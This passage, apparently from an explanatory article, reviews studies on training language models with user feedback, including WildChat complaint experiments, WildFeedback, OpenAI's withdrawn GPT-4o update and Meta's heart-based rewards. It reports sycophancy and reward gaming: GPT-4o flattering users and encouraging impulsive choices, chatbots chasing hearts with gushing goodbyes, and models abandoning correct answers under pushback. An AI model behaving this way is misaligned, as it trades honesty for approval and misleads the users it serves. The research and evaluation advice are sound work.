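Liu and colleagues used the feedback to train two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. One method, KTO, makes praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely, without needing pairs of replies to compare. In the other methods, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for the small models to imitate. One version used random messages, another used messages whose original replies had drawn complaints, and the last also included the complaint in the prompt. The table gives the results for WildChat on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which has longer and harder requests. GPT-4 scored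 the answers on both tests.

| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random messages | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

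Using the complaints gave the best results on the short questions but much worse ones on the hard questions. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which needs no user feedback.

Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely. In the loan conversation, for example, if the borrower replies "I'd like to see five years as well", GPT-4o-mini writes an answer that covers both periods. The small model then learns to give that answer to the original question, which mentioned only three years. A reward model given just the original message scored the answer written with the complaint higher in only 19% of pairs from the Chatbot Arena data, and in only 48% even when it was also given the complaint.

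### Why WildFeedback looks better

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) got better results from the same WildChat conversations. They gave GPT-4 a list of nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. GPT-4's labels agreed fairly well with people's, with a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. It found feedback in only 12.8% of conversations with several turns, so its definition must have been much narrower than Liu and colleagues'.

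GPT-4 then summarised what each user wanted, for instance "precise and not too elementary" answers, and wrote a new reply with that summary as an instruction. Shi and colleagues paired each new reply, as the preferred one, with the reply that had annoyed the user, which gave them 20,281 pairs. They trained three small models to imitate the preferred replies and then used DPO on the pairs.

All three models improved on all three public benchmarks. Phi 3, for example, rose from 15.4% to 32.4% on Arena-Hard. But Shi and colleagues also trained the models on pairs made without user feedback, in which GPT-4 wrote two answers to a stock request and picked the better one. That raised Phi 3 to 30.5%, so the users' feedback may account for only about two of the 17 points. On two of the three benchmarks, Qwen 2 did slightly worse with the feedback than without it. The feedback helped Qwen 2 more when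 it wrote both replies itself. Its Arena-Hard score then rose to 36.1%, compared with 29.2% after similar training without feedback.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their main results suggest. In both, much of the improvement came from a stronger model's answers. WildFeedback's method does have some advantages. A general summary such as "prefers concise answers" is less likely than a raw complaint to add a demand the user hadn't made yet. The pairs keep the whole conversation up to the bad reply, and they show the model what to avoid as well as what to copy. But Shi and colleagues didn't test their models on WildBench, where Liu and colleagues' models did worst, so it's unclear how much these differences helped.

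Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their data over-represent unhappy users. GPT-4 detected dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in only 5,447, but people who got a good answer may have left without saying so.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to please at the expense of honesty or good judgement. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

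OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the problem. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

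OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish a test of the update without the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that data.

The checks before release also failed. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a small user trial looked positive, and OpenAI trusted the trial. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and product use, so a model that had learned to earn more thumbs-up was likely to do well in them, however it had earned them. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

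Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Whether people rate agreement higher

Controlled experiments support OpenAI's suspicion. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour, and half got one that didn't.

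Across the experiments, people rated agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return for similar advice. In the live conversations, agreement also made people 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Friendliness doesn't seem to explain the ratings, because making the replies warmer had no significant effect on perceived quality. However, the experiments compared approval only with disapproval, not with a neutral chatbot, so the higher ratings may partly reflect a dislike of criticism.

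*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* offered 500 people all three options.

Participants in this 2026 study talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

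More flattery doesn't always earn higher ratings, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same model four sets of instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with it. On a five-point scale, the version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 0.64 points lower for satisfaction and 0.78 lower for respect than the baseline, which had no special instructions. But the two versions told to be sycophantic did no better than the baseline, which already agreed with users often.

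In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. At the end, 81.9% of the accurate version's answers were still right, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. The participants never saw those answers, so they didn't knowingly prefer wrong answers. The accurate version may also have sounded colder. Even so, a developer who trained on satisfaction ratings alone would have favoured the less accurate model.

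### What Meta found when it trained on user signals

Han and colleagues' experiment with hearts shows both the appeal and the drawbacks of such signals. Their reward model predicted the chance that a reply would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active a week later, although this doesn't show that the replies they gave hearts to kept them active.

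Han and colleagues then trained a chatbot on three rewards, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and either 0.1 or 0.3 for predicted hearts. In a live test, the smaller weight produced 9.7% more hearts than training without that reward, and the larger weight produced 28% more. But helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The chatbot became bubblier, and when the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, it began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!" The model that predicted hearts also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. The researchers recommend using this model to screen new chatbot versions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

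*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later report from Meta, is more negative. It describes models that predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, their scores closely matched the ordinary reward model's, but the team judged them unsuitable as a direct reward after an experiment failed.

The reasons apply to the loan conversation. Users often skipped the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and gave it to the concrete answer that followed, so the reward would discourage reply 1. They also tended to give it at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common, so the polite closing in reply 4 would get credit for the whole exchange. The models also relied too much on how happy the user had seemed earlier. The share of positive ratings differed greatly between some activities, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model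 could predict the thumbs by recognising the activity without judging the reply.

Meta's team gave the signals a more limited role. The chatbot writes several replies, and the team uses predicted user reactions to help rank them when selecting replies for training.

### Turning user feedback into something reliable

User feedback is most useful for finding failures. Suppose 5% of all replies contain a serious fault, but 30% of those with a thumbs-down do. Trained raters would find about 10 faulty replies if they checked 200 at random, and about 60 if they checked 200 with a thumbs-down. They can then explain what went wrong and write or choose a better reply, which gives developers information that a thumbs-down doesn't include. A sudden rise in complaints after an update is also a good reason to investigate, even if the normal rate is hard to interpret.

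Raters should also check a random sample of unrated replies. A borrower who believes the 327.78-euro figure won't complain about it, so checking only complaints would miss the error. If the sample contains many faults, the developer knows that a lack of complaints doesn't mean the replies are good.

Before using any user signal as a reward, a developer should compare it with trained raters' judgements of the same replies. The eBay stars would have failed this check. The comparison should cover each type of task separately, since a signal can look accurate overall when it only separates popular activities from unpopular ones. The developer should also repeat eBay's test with shuffled ratings. If models trained on real and shuffled ratings perform equally well, the model trained on real ratings has learned nothing from them.

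The developer also needs conversations in which pleasing the user conflicts with being right. For example, a tester could wrongly insist that the loan costs 327.78 euros a month and count how often the model agrees, before and after training. To measure the new reward's effect, the developer should train two versions of the model that differ only in that reward. Paid raters who haven't seen the users' thumbs should then compare the two.
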